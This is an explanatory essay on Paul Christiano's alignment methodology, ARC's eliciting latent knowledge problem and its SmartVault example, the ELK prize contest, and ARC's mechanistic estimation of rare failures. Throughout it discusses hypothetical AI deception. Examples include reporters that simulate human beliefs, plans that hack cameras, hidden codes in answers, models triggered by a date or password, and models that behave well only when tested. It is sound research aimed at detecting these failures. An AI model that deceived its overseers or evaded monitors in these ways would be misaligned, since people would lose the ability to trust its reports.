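In the comments on *My research methodology*, Rohin Shah, a researcher who also wrote an alignment newsletter, pointed out that people had described translation as a hard case for amplification years earlier, and asked what had changed. Christiano's account in those comments differs from the story that he proposed two methods, discovered that they were flawed and went back to theory.

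Christiano remembered discussing the translation example at a workshop, which he thought was in 2016. At the time, he hoped the learning itself could happen inside amplification, with the copies working through the evidence. He thought he had always been able to describe some way amplification might fail. He may have been most optimistic while writing about an early version called ALBA, but by the time he finished, he could describe how it might fail too. Even so, until mid-2017 he thought it plausible that something like iterated amplification would work without too many big changes.

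By early 2018 Christiano believed it needed more fundamental new ingredients, and he was discussing this with colleagues at OpenAI, mainly Irving. He already held this view when the debate and amplification papers came out later that year.

Christiano's later essays mostly explained concerns he already had. He said that *Inaccessible Information*, published in June 2020, did not mean he had become more pessimistic. When he proposed imitative generalization a month later, he was more hopeful than he had been in June. By March 2021 he had a failure story for the most obvious versions of that proposal.

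Christiano also rejected the idea that he had returned to theory because of these problems. He had paused his theoretical work to help start applied work, and returned for several reasons. He wrote that the explanation was "definitely not" that he now believed the algorithms weren't ready. He did think the years of applied work were a large part of why his views were changing more slowly.

Irving knew about the same concerns but, as Christiano remembered it, was never as worried. Christiano attributed this partly to method, since he cared about the worst case while Irving wanted something good enough to work in practice. This is only Christiano's account, but it suggests that they already held different standards when they were writing the debate paper together.

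Christiano did not treat a failure story as a prediction. Replying to a critic who considered egregious misalignment the default outcome, he guessed that his optimism about new alignment techniques might account for a 25 to 50 percent reduction in the total risk. They disagreed more about whether developers could improvise until early AI systems had completely changed the situation, which he thought much more likely than the critic did.

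### Objections to the method

The stories often involve models that nobody expects to see, such as a network that simulates atoms or applies rules of logic one at a time. Christiano acknowledged this and told Filan that he was usually "pretty lax" about plausibility. But he expected powerful models to do some things that resemble logical deduction or physical simulation, and doubted that a method would work on the complicated versions if it failed on the simple ones. A larger, messier model is more likely to have some part that people can understand, but less likely to be understandable throughout. He had not seen any alignment scheme that worked because models were complex. This is a good reason to start with simple cases, though it doesn't show that a method has to pass all of them to be useful.

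Shah mainly questioned how to decide when a story counts against an algorithm. The underlying worry, he wrote, is that developers can't fully control what patterns of thought a model learns, and someone could raise that against any algorithm. Christiano answered that a story has to end in a specific disaster and explain how the model was thinking and why that thinking led to the disaster. He would keep filling in details until the story contradicted something or he ran out of reasonable questions. Shah thought this was sensible but doubted he could reproduce Christiano's judgments. This is a weakness in the standard, because two careful researchers could apply it to the same proposal and disagree.

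A low bar for stories may also rule out too much. A commenter called Ofer offered one story against every competitive scheme that uses AI helpers. The story was that there may be no model both capable enough to help and weak enough for people to trust without other helpers.

Christiano's best defense was a comparison with early cryptography, where researchers began with informal stories about how someone might learn a secret and only gradually arrived at exact definitions of security. He admitted that the comparison is imperfect, because nobody can specify every detail of a story about the world, whereas a theorist can fully specify a graph that defeats an algorithm.

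Wei Dai, who has worked in cryptography, drew the opposite lesson from that field. Attackers have broken systems that came with security proofs, and Dai asked why this record had not made Christiano more pessimistic. Christiano replied that theorists can usually describe possible attacks on a real system, and that mostly the problem is that few people care enough to act on them. He expected that someone had described the attacks Dai had in mind before anyone built the systems, at least if the systems had received formal scrutiny. He had not checked this case by case, and said he might become more pessimistic if he studied examples in which the analysis had gone wrong in subtle and surprising ways.

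Dai asked what else Christiano would want before letting such an algorithm become superintelligent. Christiano listed proofs of key properties where possible, tests on inputs chosen to cause failure, and measurements of how the algorithm behaved as it grew. He would also make the training as bad as possible while keeping the conditions his safety argument relied on, then check whether the model still behaved well.

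## What is eliciting latent knowledge, and why is it unsolved?

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when its overseers cannot check the answer. For example, a model that predicts video well may learn many things that no camera shows. The problem grew out of Christiano's doubts about amplification, debate and imitative generalization, and by the end of 2021 it was the focus of ARC's research. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) sets out the problem, goes through nine ways to train an honest model, and describes how each could fail.

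### The SmartVault

Their main example, the SmartVault, has the same structure as Christiano's thought experiment about an AI that tampers with its cameras. The SmartVault is a building that protects a diamond with so many sensors and moving parts that no person could operate it well, so an AI does. A trained model, called the predictor, predicts what the camera would show after each possible sequence of actions, and a search program carries out the sequence whose predicted video people are expected to rate highest. Some sequences that end with a good picture feed the camera a false image or let a thief replace the diamond with a fake, and nothing in the search rules them out.

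More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues did not want to rely on them. An elaborate enough plan might defeat them all, and developers would have to add sensors faster than their own AI could defeat them. They preferred to ask the AI. If the predictor correctly predicts that a hacked camera will show a diamond, its calculations must somehow reflect the hacking. So they added a reporter, a second output that uses those calculations to answer questions in ordinary language. If the reporter honestly answers that a plan will leave the pedestal empty, people can reject the plan without understanding how the theft works.

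ARC limited the problem to plain questions like this one, where anyone who knew the facts would agree on the answer. ARC had no formal definition of what a model "knows", but it could still recognize clear failures, such as when a model predicts the footage correctly because it expects a fake diamond, yet reports that the real one is in the room.

### Two reporters that fit the same data

To train the reporter, developers need questions with known answers. The obvious source is easy cases, in which a weak AI runs the vault and people can spot any tampering. The made-up dataset below has four easy cases and one harder case from later use. The question in each case is whether the diamond is in the vault.

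| Case | What happens | What the camera shows | Trainer's label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | Nobody comes | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training 2 | A thief walks out with the diamond | An empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| Training 3 | The vault traps a thief | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training 4 | A thief tapes a photo over the lens and takes the diamond | A photo with tape around it | No | No | No |
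| Later use | A thief hacks the camera and takes the diamond | The diamond | None | No | Yes |

The direct translator finds the part of the predictor's calculations that represents the diamond and puts it into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person watching the predicted video would believe and gives that as its answer. Both get all four training cases right, so the training data don't favor either one. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* compares the outcome to a coin flip. If training produces the human simulator, the search can again choose plans that hack the cameras, because those plans now produce a reassuring answer as well as a good picture.

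Mistakes in the labels can even give the human simulator a higher score than the honest reporter. If the trainer overlooks the tape in the fourth case and writes "yes", the human simulator makes the same mistake and still scores four out of four, while the honest reporter scores three. Christiano and colleagues set this problem aside. They saw several ways to reduce errors, such as rechecking the few labels that most affect the reporter's behavior. They thought the harder problem was that training could favor the human simulator even when every label was right.

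### Better training data

The 2021 report turns Christiano's method of failure stories into a game between a "builder", who proposes ways to train the reporter, and a "breaker", who looks for cases where those methods would fail. Training on easy questions failed because it could produce the human simulator, so the builder looked for cases where the label is right but a person watching would be wrong.

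In one version, a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the observers, and then labels what happened. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, but the observers check only numbers 12, 17 and 90, find nothing, and conclude that the diamond is safe. A reporter that imitates the observers makes the same mistake, but the direct translator answers correctly.

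The breaker replies with a reporter that imitates a more thorough observer who checks for all 100 weaknesses. This reporter gets every training case right. But a more capable AI might find a 101st weakness, such as a way to corrupt the camera's memory using physics that people do not understand, and the reporter would miss it.

The builder could try to teach people that physics, with help from AI assistants trained by amplification or debate. Christiano and colleagues assumed for the sake of argument that these methods work. Even then, explaining something may take more computation than learning it. For example, they suggested that a more powerful version of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, might take much less computation to train than a model that could explain why a particular protein folds as it does. A competitive solution can use only slightly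 more computation than the unsafe system, so the assistants may reach that limit before people understand everything the predictor does. The reporter could then simulate these better-informed people and fail on questions beyond their knowledge.

Imitative generalization could avoid the effort of explanation, but the breaker can reuse Christiano's earlier story against it. The manual that predicts best may contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber", so people still would not know how to label the video.

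### Matching a model's concepts to human ones

Ontology identification is the problem of working out how the concepts a model uses to represent the world correspond to human concepts. To study it, Christiano and colleagues assumed that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a network of variables in which arrows show which variables depend on which others, and probabilities describe how strongly.

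A person's network might have one variable for where the diamond is, with the values "in the vault", "in a robber's bag" and "out of the country". The predictor's network might have a variable for each point in space, recording what is there. A direct translator could go through the points until it found the diamond, then check which of the three descriptions fits. This translator is easy to write down because the meaning of each of the predictor's variables is given in the example, but nobody has a list of what the variables in a trained neural network mean.

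The report gives a more precise example using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die depending on how many of their neighbors are alive. The predictor tracks every cell. The people in this world see only the number of live cells in large blocks, and they explain what they see in terms of objects, such as one of size 5 that moves diagonally. To report whether that object is in a given place, the direct translator needs the exact pattern of cells that makes it up, while the human simulator needs only the people's rules for how objects behave. If the objects consisted of millions of cells, the patterns could take far more space to write down than the rules.

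ARC doubted that real mismatches would be as neat as those between cells and objects, or atoms and diamonds. It worried most about models that do some of their reasoning in ways people would not recognize as concepts. It had some hope because, if aliens gave people the code that runs the universe, finding the people and chairs in it might take far less time than discovering the physics, and the right match might be obvious once found. But Christiano and colleagues could not say how to recognize the right match for an arbitrary model, so they had no way to train for it.

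They were also unsure how much of ELK's remaining difficulty lay in ontology identification. It might be 50 percent or only 5 percent. Much of the rest concerned models that learn or plan internally while they run, and so build up further knowledge that the reporter would have to find.

### Penalizing the human simulator

If both reporters give the same answers in training, developers have to choose between them on some other basis. They can add a regularizer, a penalty that depends on how the reporter works, to the training score.

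The simplest choice is to penalize complexity. A human simulator must contain a description of how people reason, while a direct translator needs only a kind of dictionary. If the description takes 10 million numbers and the dictionary takes 1 million (both figures are invented), the penalty favors the translator. But the dictionary may have to grow with the predictor, while the description of human reasoning stays the same size. If a much larger predictor needs a dictionary of 100 million numbers, the same penalty favors the simulator. The Game of Life example shows how this could happen.

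The builder could penalize computation time instead. The human simulator has to reason from the video to a belief for every question, while the translator can look up what the predictor has already worked out. But if the answer depends on a large share of the predictor's ten trillion variables, looking it up may be slow too, and the simulator will be faster if human reasoning about the training cases is fairly easy. Harder cases do not necessarily fix this. A human simulator would take a very long time to work out what an encrypted message says, but the predictor can't decrypt it either, so the translator has no answer to look up. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that a cleverer set of questions would work, and they considered this approach more promising than the earlier ones.

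A third penalty relies on the predictor computing the video last. The human simulator needs that video, while the translator needs only the earlier calculations about the diamond, so the builder penalizes the reporter for all the computation behind whatever it reads. Suppose a thief puts a fake screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond at minute 2, and the screen tears at minute 10. Asked whether the diamond is still there, the translator can answer "no" once the predictor has worked out minute 2. The simulator needs the predictor to work out minute 10 as well, because its answer depends on whether people will notice the theft.

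In the breaker's version, the thief first rigs the camera so that nobody will ever see anything wrong, and will steal the diamond only if the theft can go undetected. Once the camera is rigged, the predictor can tell that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not whether it will actually be safe. A reporter can save time by answering "yes" as soon as it establishes either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so. If this shortcut ever helps in training, the reporter may learn it and will then give the wrong answer about this thief.

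The builder can also compare answers across many cases. In one of the report's examples, the vault stops a thief 1 percent of the time. Some of its plans include a step that looks innocent but leads to camera tampering 49 percent of the time. The predictor has learned this rate, but people think it is 1 percent. They would therefore expect the diamond to look safe in about 2 percent of these cases, but it looks safe in about half.

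The human simulator explains the safe-looking videos as a person would, attributing about half to tampering and half to a successful defense. Across all the cases, it reports each about 25 percent of the time but almost never both. Two unrelated events with those frequencies would coincide about 6 percent of the time. Tampering and defense are in fact unrelated here, and the direct translator's answers would reflect that, so developers could penalize the simulator for the pattern. The breaker suggested that a dishonest reporter could look for such patterns and adjust its answers to hide them, perhaps with less effort than honest translation would take. Christiano and colleagues called this argument "very far from watertight."

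Christiano put the chance that ELK has a worst-case solution at about 50 percent, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25 percent. The team had first thought the main difficulty was finding any training score that favors the translator. But several of their penalties now seemed to handle the simplest version of that problem, and they no longer knew whether there was a fundamental obstacle.

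### The prize contest

In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *Prizes for ELK proposals* invited the public to take the builder's role and propose a training strategy, with prizes of $5,000 to $50,000. A winning entry did not have to solve ELK, but it had to handle every counterexample ARC had listed, so that the breaker would need a new one. ARC also wanted to help more people understand the problem well enough to work on it.

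In the first round of its ELK contest, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and paid $70,000 to eight of them, according to *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. By the end of the contest, ARC had received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won the top prize, which ARC had reserved for an idea that was new to it and either very promising or hard to break. The number and quality of the entries impressed ARC, but most explored approaches it had already considered.

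ARC grouped the proposals by the counterexamples that defeated them. These were some of the main families:

| Proposal | Why it might favor honesty | ARC's counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with the predictor's internal state | A safe diamond and a hacked camera can give the same video but different internal states | The reporter uses the state like a roll of dice to pick one of the stories that fit the video |
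| Penalize reporters that resemble a model of human behavior | A human simulator should contain similar machinery | The reporter contains a human simulator so scrambled that nobody can detect or reuse it |
| Reward answers that help a second AI | True answers should carry useful information | The reporter hides a code in its wording, or in answers to questions that people can't settle |
| Train reporters for a series of gradually larger predictors | Updating an honest reporter should be easier than replacing it | The predictor adds a completely new way of predicting, and the reporter simulates people for that part |
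| Train in simulations where developers know the truth | The labels stay correct even when the video would fool people | The simulations are not realistic enough, and honesty in them may not carry over to the real world |

Other entrants proposed that honest answers should change smoothly. In a series of thefts, for example, a thief might take one second to put a screen in front of the camera, then half a second, then a quarter, until on the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two frames. The direct translator treats the ninth and tenth attempts almost alike, while the human simulator reports the first nine thefts and then says that the diamond is safe. Developers could therefore penalize a reporter whose answers jump when the predictor's internal state barely changes. But a predictor might store information as sentences, where adding the word "not" is a tiny change that reverses the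 meaning, so an honest reporter's answers would jump too.

The contest forced the breaker to assume more. Some proposals to reward useful answers also limited the reporter's choice of words and checked its answers against each other, which made a hidden code much harder to use. To defeat these proposals, ARC had to assume that the reporter could still find facts it was free to make up, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. ARC considered this a substantial extra assumption and gave the proposals full prizes. It gave only honorable mentions to proposals that a simple code in the wording could defeat.

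### The end-of-2022 target

In its 2021 report, ARC hoped to see significant progress by the end of 2022, either toward a solution or toward a clear sense of why the problem is hard. When the contest results came out in March 2022, ARC had been working on ELK for about nine months. It had mostly ruled out solving the problem with a simple trick but had not found a core obstacle, and one of its researchers put the chance of a complete worst-case solution at about a third.

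By late 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had changed its approach. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposed checking whether the diamond appears on camera for the usual reason or for some other one. That requires an explanation of why the predictor expects to see a diamond, and ARC thought there was a good chance that such explanations would be impossible to find. The new approach was at best partial progress toward the report's own target, since the year ended with neither a solution nor a counterexample showing why none could exist.

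ELK was still unsolved years later. *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* reports that a method from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which marks verified facts and people's claims differently in training data, does not fully solve it. In 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) still referred visitors to its website to the 2021 report for an account of its broader agenda. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano gave ARC about a 10 percent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. That estimate is not directly comparable with the 50 percent estimate from 2021, which concerned whether a solution exists at all and had no deadline.

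### Would anyone train such a model?

ELK also faces the objection that its failure stories involve models nobody expects to see. Real neural networks do not reason with one enormous Bayes net. They probably mix rules of thumb, correlations and methods nobody has identified. ARC acknowledged in the contest announcement that these failures "may or may not come up in practice."

Christiano and colleagues replied that such a predictor is possible, which is enough under the worst-case standard. They also argued, as Christiano did when defending his failure stories in general, that a method that fails on simple models is unlikely to work on messy ones. They expected messiness mostly to delay the problem. As a rough illustration, a method that fails when a pure Bayes net reaches a billion parameters might work until a realistic model reaches a trillion, since most of the realistic model's parameters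 would be used for other things.

That makes it hard to rely on messiness for protection, but it does not show that ordinary training would produce the human simulator. Language models may think mostly in human concepts, as Christiano and colleagues granted, and if so, training on easy questions might be enough. They thought that optimists about alignment tend to assume either that models will think this way or that weaker AI systems, supervised by methods such as debate, will help find a solution before the problem becomes serious. Experiments can partly settle whether the first assumption holds for a given model, and researchers have since run some, but easy tests may not be enough. In late 2022, ARC suggested toy versions of ELK, such as a small grid with a robber, a diamond and two cameras, and expected straightforward training to work on them because nothing in those settings made the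 human simulator easier to learn.

A commenter on the contest results argued that the worst-case standard was a mistake. The commenter wrote that training data never determine a single model, so any solution has to assume something about how models are structured, and a method that must work for every model cannot make such assumptions. The 2021 report gives this some support, since several of its penalties favored honesty for some predictors but failed once the breaker made the predictor larger or easier to describe. ARC did not intend to settle for an easier version of the problem until it found a counterexample that looked fundamental.

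In the report, Christiano and colleagues also describe what they would do if handed a powerful AI with little time to prepare. They would train many reporters with different data and penalties, and treat a plan as suspect if even one reported tampering. A reporter that imitates people is unlikely to report a theft that no person could see, so a single alarm could outweigh a majority that reported no tampering. This stops working if training rewards reporters for raising alarms or for disagreeing with one another. Christiano and colleagues thought these measures could plausibly work in practice for ontology identification, but would almost certainly fail for large models that plan or learn internally.

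## Can heuristic explanations replace testing a model on samples?

ARC's new approach to ELK in late 2022 depended on explaining why the SmartVault's predictor expects the camera to show a diamond. ARC was looking for a heuristic explanation, which accounts for a computation's behavior and supports good estimates without being a proof.

ARC does not expect people to read these explanations. Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues (2025), in *Competing with sampling*, imagine an explanation in a formal language, perhaps as large as the neural network and just as hard for a person to follow. An algorithm would use it to estimate how the network behaves. Most other research on the inside of neural networks aims to give people a partial understanding of them.

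### Presuming independence

In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), Christiano, Neyman and Xu started from how mathematicians make educated guesses. They asked whether a general method exists for making estimates that treat quantities as unrelated until someone points out a connection.

Twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by two, are a standard example. Near one million, about one number in 14 is prime. If a number and the number two above it were prime independently of each other, both would be prime about once in 190 tries. This estimate is a little too low, because if one of the two is odd, so is the other, and odd numbers are more likely to be prime. Someone who notices this can correct the estimate. Neither argument is a proof, but this kind of reasoning led mathematicians to expect infinitely many twin primes.

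Michael Winer, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), worked through a longer example in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026). The task is to estimate how many of the numbers up to 2^30, or about 1.07 billion, have an even number of prime factors. Repeated factors count separately, so 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three. Each number i gets a score, λ(i), of +1 for an even count and −1 for an odd one, and S is the average score across all 2^30 numbers. S is zero if exactly half the numbers have an even count.

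Suppose someone factors m = 1,000 of these numbers and finds 480 with an even count and 520 with an odd count (invented figures). The 1,000 values of λ add up to −40. There are two ways to use them:

| | Sampling | Mechanistic estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Formula for S | (1/m) Σ λ(i) | (1/2^30) Σ λ(i) |
| Estimate of S | −0.04 | −0.00000004 |
| Numbers with an even count | about 515,400,000 | 536,870,892 |

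Both sums run over the same 1,000 numbers. The sampling formula assumes that the other billion numbers look like those 1,000. The mechanistic formula instead assumes that λ is +1 half the time and that its value at one number gives no information about its value at another. The 1,000 results therefore shift its estimate only slightly, to 20 below half.

The mechanistic estimate is much better here because the true share is extremely close to half. Mathematicians had already proved the first assumption. Winer noted that the second would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, which was unproved at the time. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the hypothesis with the AI model Claude in November 2026.

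A mechanistic estimate can also be badly wrong. *Competing with sampling* describes a function that seems, on a simple analysis, to average zero, but returns 1 on all 100 of the inputs tested, out of 2^n possible inputs. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator would have to give 100/2^n, which is almost zero, unless someone supplies an explanation of why the function returns 1.

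ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but its working rule is never to assume that unseen behavior resembles seen behavior. Even passing 100 tests out of 100 would not justify that assumption, because a model that behaves well only when it is being tested would pass them too. The rule applies to the parts of a model as well as the whole. An estimator may examine randomly chosen inputs or parts, as long as it infers nothing about the rest from the results.

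### Estimating rare failures

ARC has two uses in mind for these estimates. One is low-probability estimation, which means estimating how often a model does something too rare to show up in tests. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) gave the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Tests run before then might never trigger the bad behavior, and afterwards it could happen all the time.

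Neyman and colleagues describe the problem using a model M, a distribution D of inputs x, and a catastrophe detector C, which scores an output 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. Developers want to make the average of C(M(x)) as small as possible, including on inputs someone has chosen to make it large. If the average is one in a billion, they need about a billion samples to see one failure.

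Suppose an analysis of C shows that it outputs 1 only when three conditions all hold, and that each holds for one input in a million. If an analysis of M and D also shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of catastrophe is 10^−6 × 10^−6 × 10^−6 = 10^−18. Sampling would need about 10^18 runs to detect a probability this small, while estimating the probability of each condition separately takes about three million runs in total.

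The answer depends heavily on the claim that the three conditions are independent. If they always held on the same inputs, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate that assumes independence. A model that waits for a signal before misbehaving could produce that pattern, so an explanation has to include any such connection between the conditions. A clever enough model might also fool the detector, a problem that Neyman and colleagues acknowledged but mostly left for later work.

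Wu and Hilton ran the first experiments on language models, in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). They used small transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, with one to four layers. The rare event was a particular word or word fragment becoming the model's top choice for what comes next. They compared two types of method with ordinary sampling:

- Importance sampling searches for inputs that make the rare output more likely, tries those inputs more often, and then corrects for having done so. If the search makes an input 1,000 times more common than usual, each rare output it produces counts as a thousandth of one.
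- Activation extrapolation runs ordinary inputs and records the scores the model gives to possible next words. It fits a probability distribution to those scores and works out how often the rare word would come first, even if it never did in the sample.

Importance sampling and activation extrapolation both did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. This was somewhat discouraging for ARC, whose later methods have more in common with activation extrapolation. But importance sampling relies on finding inputs that come close to triggering the behavior. In the kind of case ARC most wants to handle, such as a model that shows the behavior only when given a secret password, there may be nothing to guide that search.

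### Detecting the wrong reason

The other use is mechanistic anomaly detection, which is closer to the original ELK problem. Developers would explain why the model does well in training, and check whether each new output looks good for the same reason. Suppose a plan for the SmartVault leads to a video that shows the diamond only because someone has hacked the camera. An explanation based on locks and guards would not account for that video, so the developers could reject the plan without understanding the hack.

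If this worked, Winer wrote, it would fix both deceptive models and models that cheat to get reward. But he could not "even begin to articulate" how it would work, and he did not think anyone else at ARC could explain it either. This is the part of the program that most directly addresses ELK, but as of mid-2026 nobody had turned it into a precise mathematical conjecture. Many of Winer's colleagues remained optimistic, though ARC had mostly set the idea aside until it could explain why models do well.

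### Two principles

ARC is confident that explanations exist because of the no-coincidence principle, the idea that whenever a computation does something very unlikely according to a simple heuristic argument, there is a structural reason. For instance, if a neural network's average output is far from what ARC's methods predict for a random network, something about how training shaped its weights should explain the difference.

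The matching sampling principle, which ARC introduced in 2025, makes the hope easier to test. Roughly, it states that some mechanistic method can always do at least as well as sampling with the same amount of computation. In *Competing with sampling*, ARC's main version covers any type of model M, with parameters θ. It claims that there is an estimator G which, for every θ, has access to some explanation π no longer than a fixed multiple of θ, and which meets three conditions at every error tolerance ε:

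1. G takes about as long as running the model 1/ε² times.
2. G's average squared error is no worse than sampling would give in that time:
 E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))].
3. G is mechanistic.

With ε = 0.1, G has to match the accuracy of averaging 100 random runs, in about the time those runs take. Here, c is a randomly chosen question about the model, and x is the random input that the model receives with it. An earlier draft had no c, so the explanation could contain the answer. Adding c prevents this because a short explanation cannot contain the answers to every possible question.

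A circuit that takes 100 bits and outputs 0 or 1 illustrates the case for the principle. A simple analysis predicts an average output of 0.5, but the true average is about 0.49. Sampling needs around 10,000 runs to detect the difference. The average may be lower because only the first ten bits affect the output, and the circuit happens to return 1 for 49 percent of the 1,024 ways to set them. If an explanation includes the fact that the other 90 bits don't matter, the estimator can run all 1,024 cases and get the exact average with about a tenth of the work.

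An explanation is of little use if nobody can find it. ARC therefore has a second version in which one algorithm trains the model while another tracks the training and builds the explanation, taking no more than a fixed multiple of the training time. If it took as long as training, the total computing time would double, which Neyman and colleagues considered a small burden for avoiding catastrophe.

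These claims are bold. As *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) points out, they imply that someone could estimate how often one chess program beats another by reasoning about the rules and each program's strengths, without playing a game. ARC has support for the principle in simpler cases. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* reports that ARC's methods compete with sampling on several random problems, such as estimating what fraction of possible solutions satisfy a random set of logical constraints.

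ARC had also conjectured something stronger, that a mechanistic method can always beat sampling by at least a small margin. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) reported on December 4, in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, that this is false. They had found methods that achieve this margin for several problems, including random logical constraints, but an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the general claim. The counterexample does not refute the matching sampling principle, which only requires mechanistic methods to do as well as sampling. Mechanistic methods can still beat sampling by a wide margin on particular problems.

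### Random neural networks

ARC's most developed result concerns multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), a simple kind of neural network. Each layer multiplies a list of n numbers by a grid of weights and applies a fixed rule to every result. The usual rule, called ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Wu and colleagues filled the grids with random weights and set out to estimate the network's average output over random inputs, using only the weights.

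Their method is called cumulant propagation. Christiano, Neyman and Xu introduced an early form of it in 2022. Cumulants are numbers that summarize a probability distribution. The first is the average, and the second covers variance and the correlations between pairs of values. The third and higher ones measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. The algorithm starts with the cumulants of the inputs, which are known exactly, and computes each layer's cumulants from those of the previous layer.

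A made-up network with two inputs shows what the higher cumulants add. Each input follows a bell curve with average 0 and variance 1.

1. The first layer applies ReLU to both inputs. Each result has an average of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341.
2. The next neuron takes 0.6 times the first result minus 0.5 times the second. Its average is 0.040 and its variance is 0.208.
3. The network applies ReLU again. If the neuron's values followed a bell curve with that average and variance, the average output would be 0.203.

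The exact answer is 0.176. The estimate is too high because the neuron's values do not follow a bell curve, and the first two cumulants do not capture the difference. In a wide network, each neuron adds up hundreds of terms, so its distribution is closer to a bell curve. Tracking a few more cumulants then accounts for most of the remaining difference. If the algorithm tracks cumulants up to order K, its squared error shrinks as 1/n^K, so with K = 3, doubling the width n cuts the squared error to an eighth.

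For a network of width n, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a squared error of about ε². Wu and colleagues proved that their best algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε², which is n times faster. The theorem covers networks with a fixed number of layers and requires ε² to be no larger than about 1/n². It also assumes a polynomial activation function, which ReLU is not, but in experiments with ReLU the error shrank with width as predicted.

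At a width of 256, the best versions outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers (the layers between input and output) and by a factor of 10 to 100 with four. With eight, they began to do worse than sampling when they tracked fourth-order cumulants. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The algorithms often took longer to run than sampling because nobody had optimized the code.

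The rare-event test is more relevant to safety. Wu and colleagues changed the last step so that the network would output 1 only when a value exceeded 3. They gave their algorithm about as much computation as 5,695 random runs. For events rarer than about 1 in 5,695, sampling that many times does worse than guessing that the event never happens. The algorithm's typical error was still under 30 percent for events 100 times rarer than that.

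They also used the estimates to train a network of width 8 to imitate one of width 16. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. The reason may be that the method has good guarantees only for random networks, and the smaller network stops being random as it trains.

*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (Hilton, Christiano and Wu, June 2026) invited the public to improve the algorithms and offered at least $100,000 in prizes. The first round uses networks of width 256 with eight hidden layers, the depth at which ARC's own methods had started to struggle.

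### From random networks to trained ones

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* estimates the average output of untrained networks. The estimate isn't useful by itself, but the paper compares it to the base case of a proof by induction. Training starts from random weights, so ARC can now handle part of the starting point. The inductive step would be a way to update the estimate each time training changes the weights, which ARC expects to be much harder.

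Training creates structure that the current algorithm would miss. In a random network, the low-order cumulants are the largest, so the algorithm can safely drop the others, but in a trained network a few high-order cumulants may matter a great deal. ARC hopes to give the estimator "advice" that identifies them.

The full plan has four steps. Developers watch a model's training and record each new piece of structure as it appears. They turn these records into advice for a mechanistic estimator. They use the estimator to work out how likely the model is to cause a catastrophe, without needing one to occur in testing. Then they train the model to lower that probability. Winer acknowledges in the overview that much of the plan is missing.

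ARC has no complete way to describe a model's structure or to use that structure once found. Its best guess is that an explanation should resemble a compressed description of the model. For example, the rules of a few board games and a short learning program are in principle enough to reproduce AlphaZero, the game-playing system that learned by playing against itself. But running that program again would take as much computation as the original training, so a useful explanation would probably also need longer programs that run faster.

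ARC also cannot yet handle real data. Its theorems assume inputs from a known distribution, but a chatbot receives whatever people type, and no analysis of the model's weights can determine how often they ask for help with homework. Winer proposes learning about the inputs by sampling and about the model only mechanistically. Unlike people's questions, the model has been optimized to look good to people, possibly by fooling them. ARC has spent very little time on the details of this proposal.

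Obfuscated weights are a more basic obstacle. Most cryptographers believe any program can be scrambled so that nobody can learn more from its code in a reasonable time than they could by running it. If a model's weights were scrambled like this, studying them would be hopeless in the worst case. This is why ARC wants to watch the structure form during training, before anything can hide it. ARC's method might therefore not work on a finished model. David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, noted that if a company kept building on an old model, ARC might have to ask it to start from scratch.

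Finally, the plan needs a precise definition of what counts as good or catastrophic. Winer called this the most neglected part of the agenda.

### Matolcsi's objections

Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had come to doubt that the plan could work. ARC supported him in writing up his reasons, and Hilton (2025) recommended the write-up to readers in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*.

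His main objection was that some of a model's behavior can't be explained by looking inside the model. The language model GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because Barack Obama became president, and studying its weights won't reveal why he did. An explanation therefore has to take some facts as given. But if it can take "the model behaves well when people ask it to" as given, developers can't use it to learn whether the model is deceiving them. Matolcsi did not see how to decide which facts an explanation should be allowed to assume.

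He also worried that the search for the best explanation could run out of resources before it found anything related to deception. For example, a model might have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without learning that gravity causes both. The search could use up those resources rediscovering Newton's theory.

Explanations that refer to goals are also a problem, because they can fail to distinguish real success from faked success. In a world full of agents, there is often no shorter explanation. For example, people expect food in a shop because the staff are competent and it is their job to stock the shelves. But "the AI wants the camera to show a diamond and is good at getting what it wants" explains the video equally well whether the AI honestly guarded the diamond or faked the footage.

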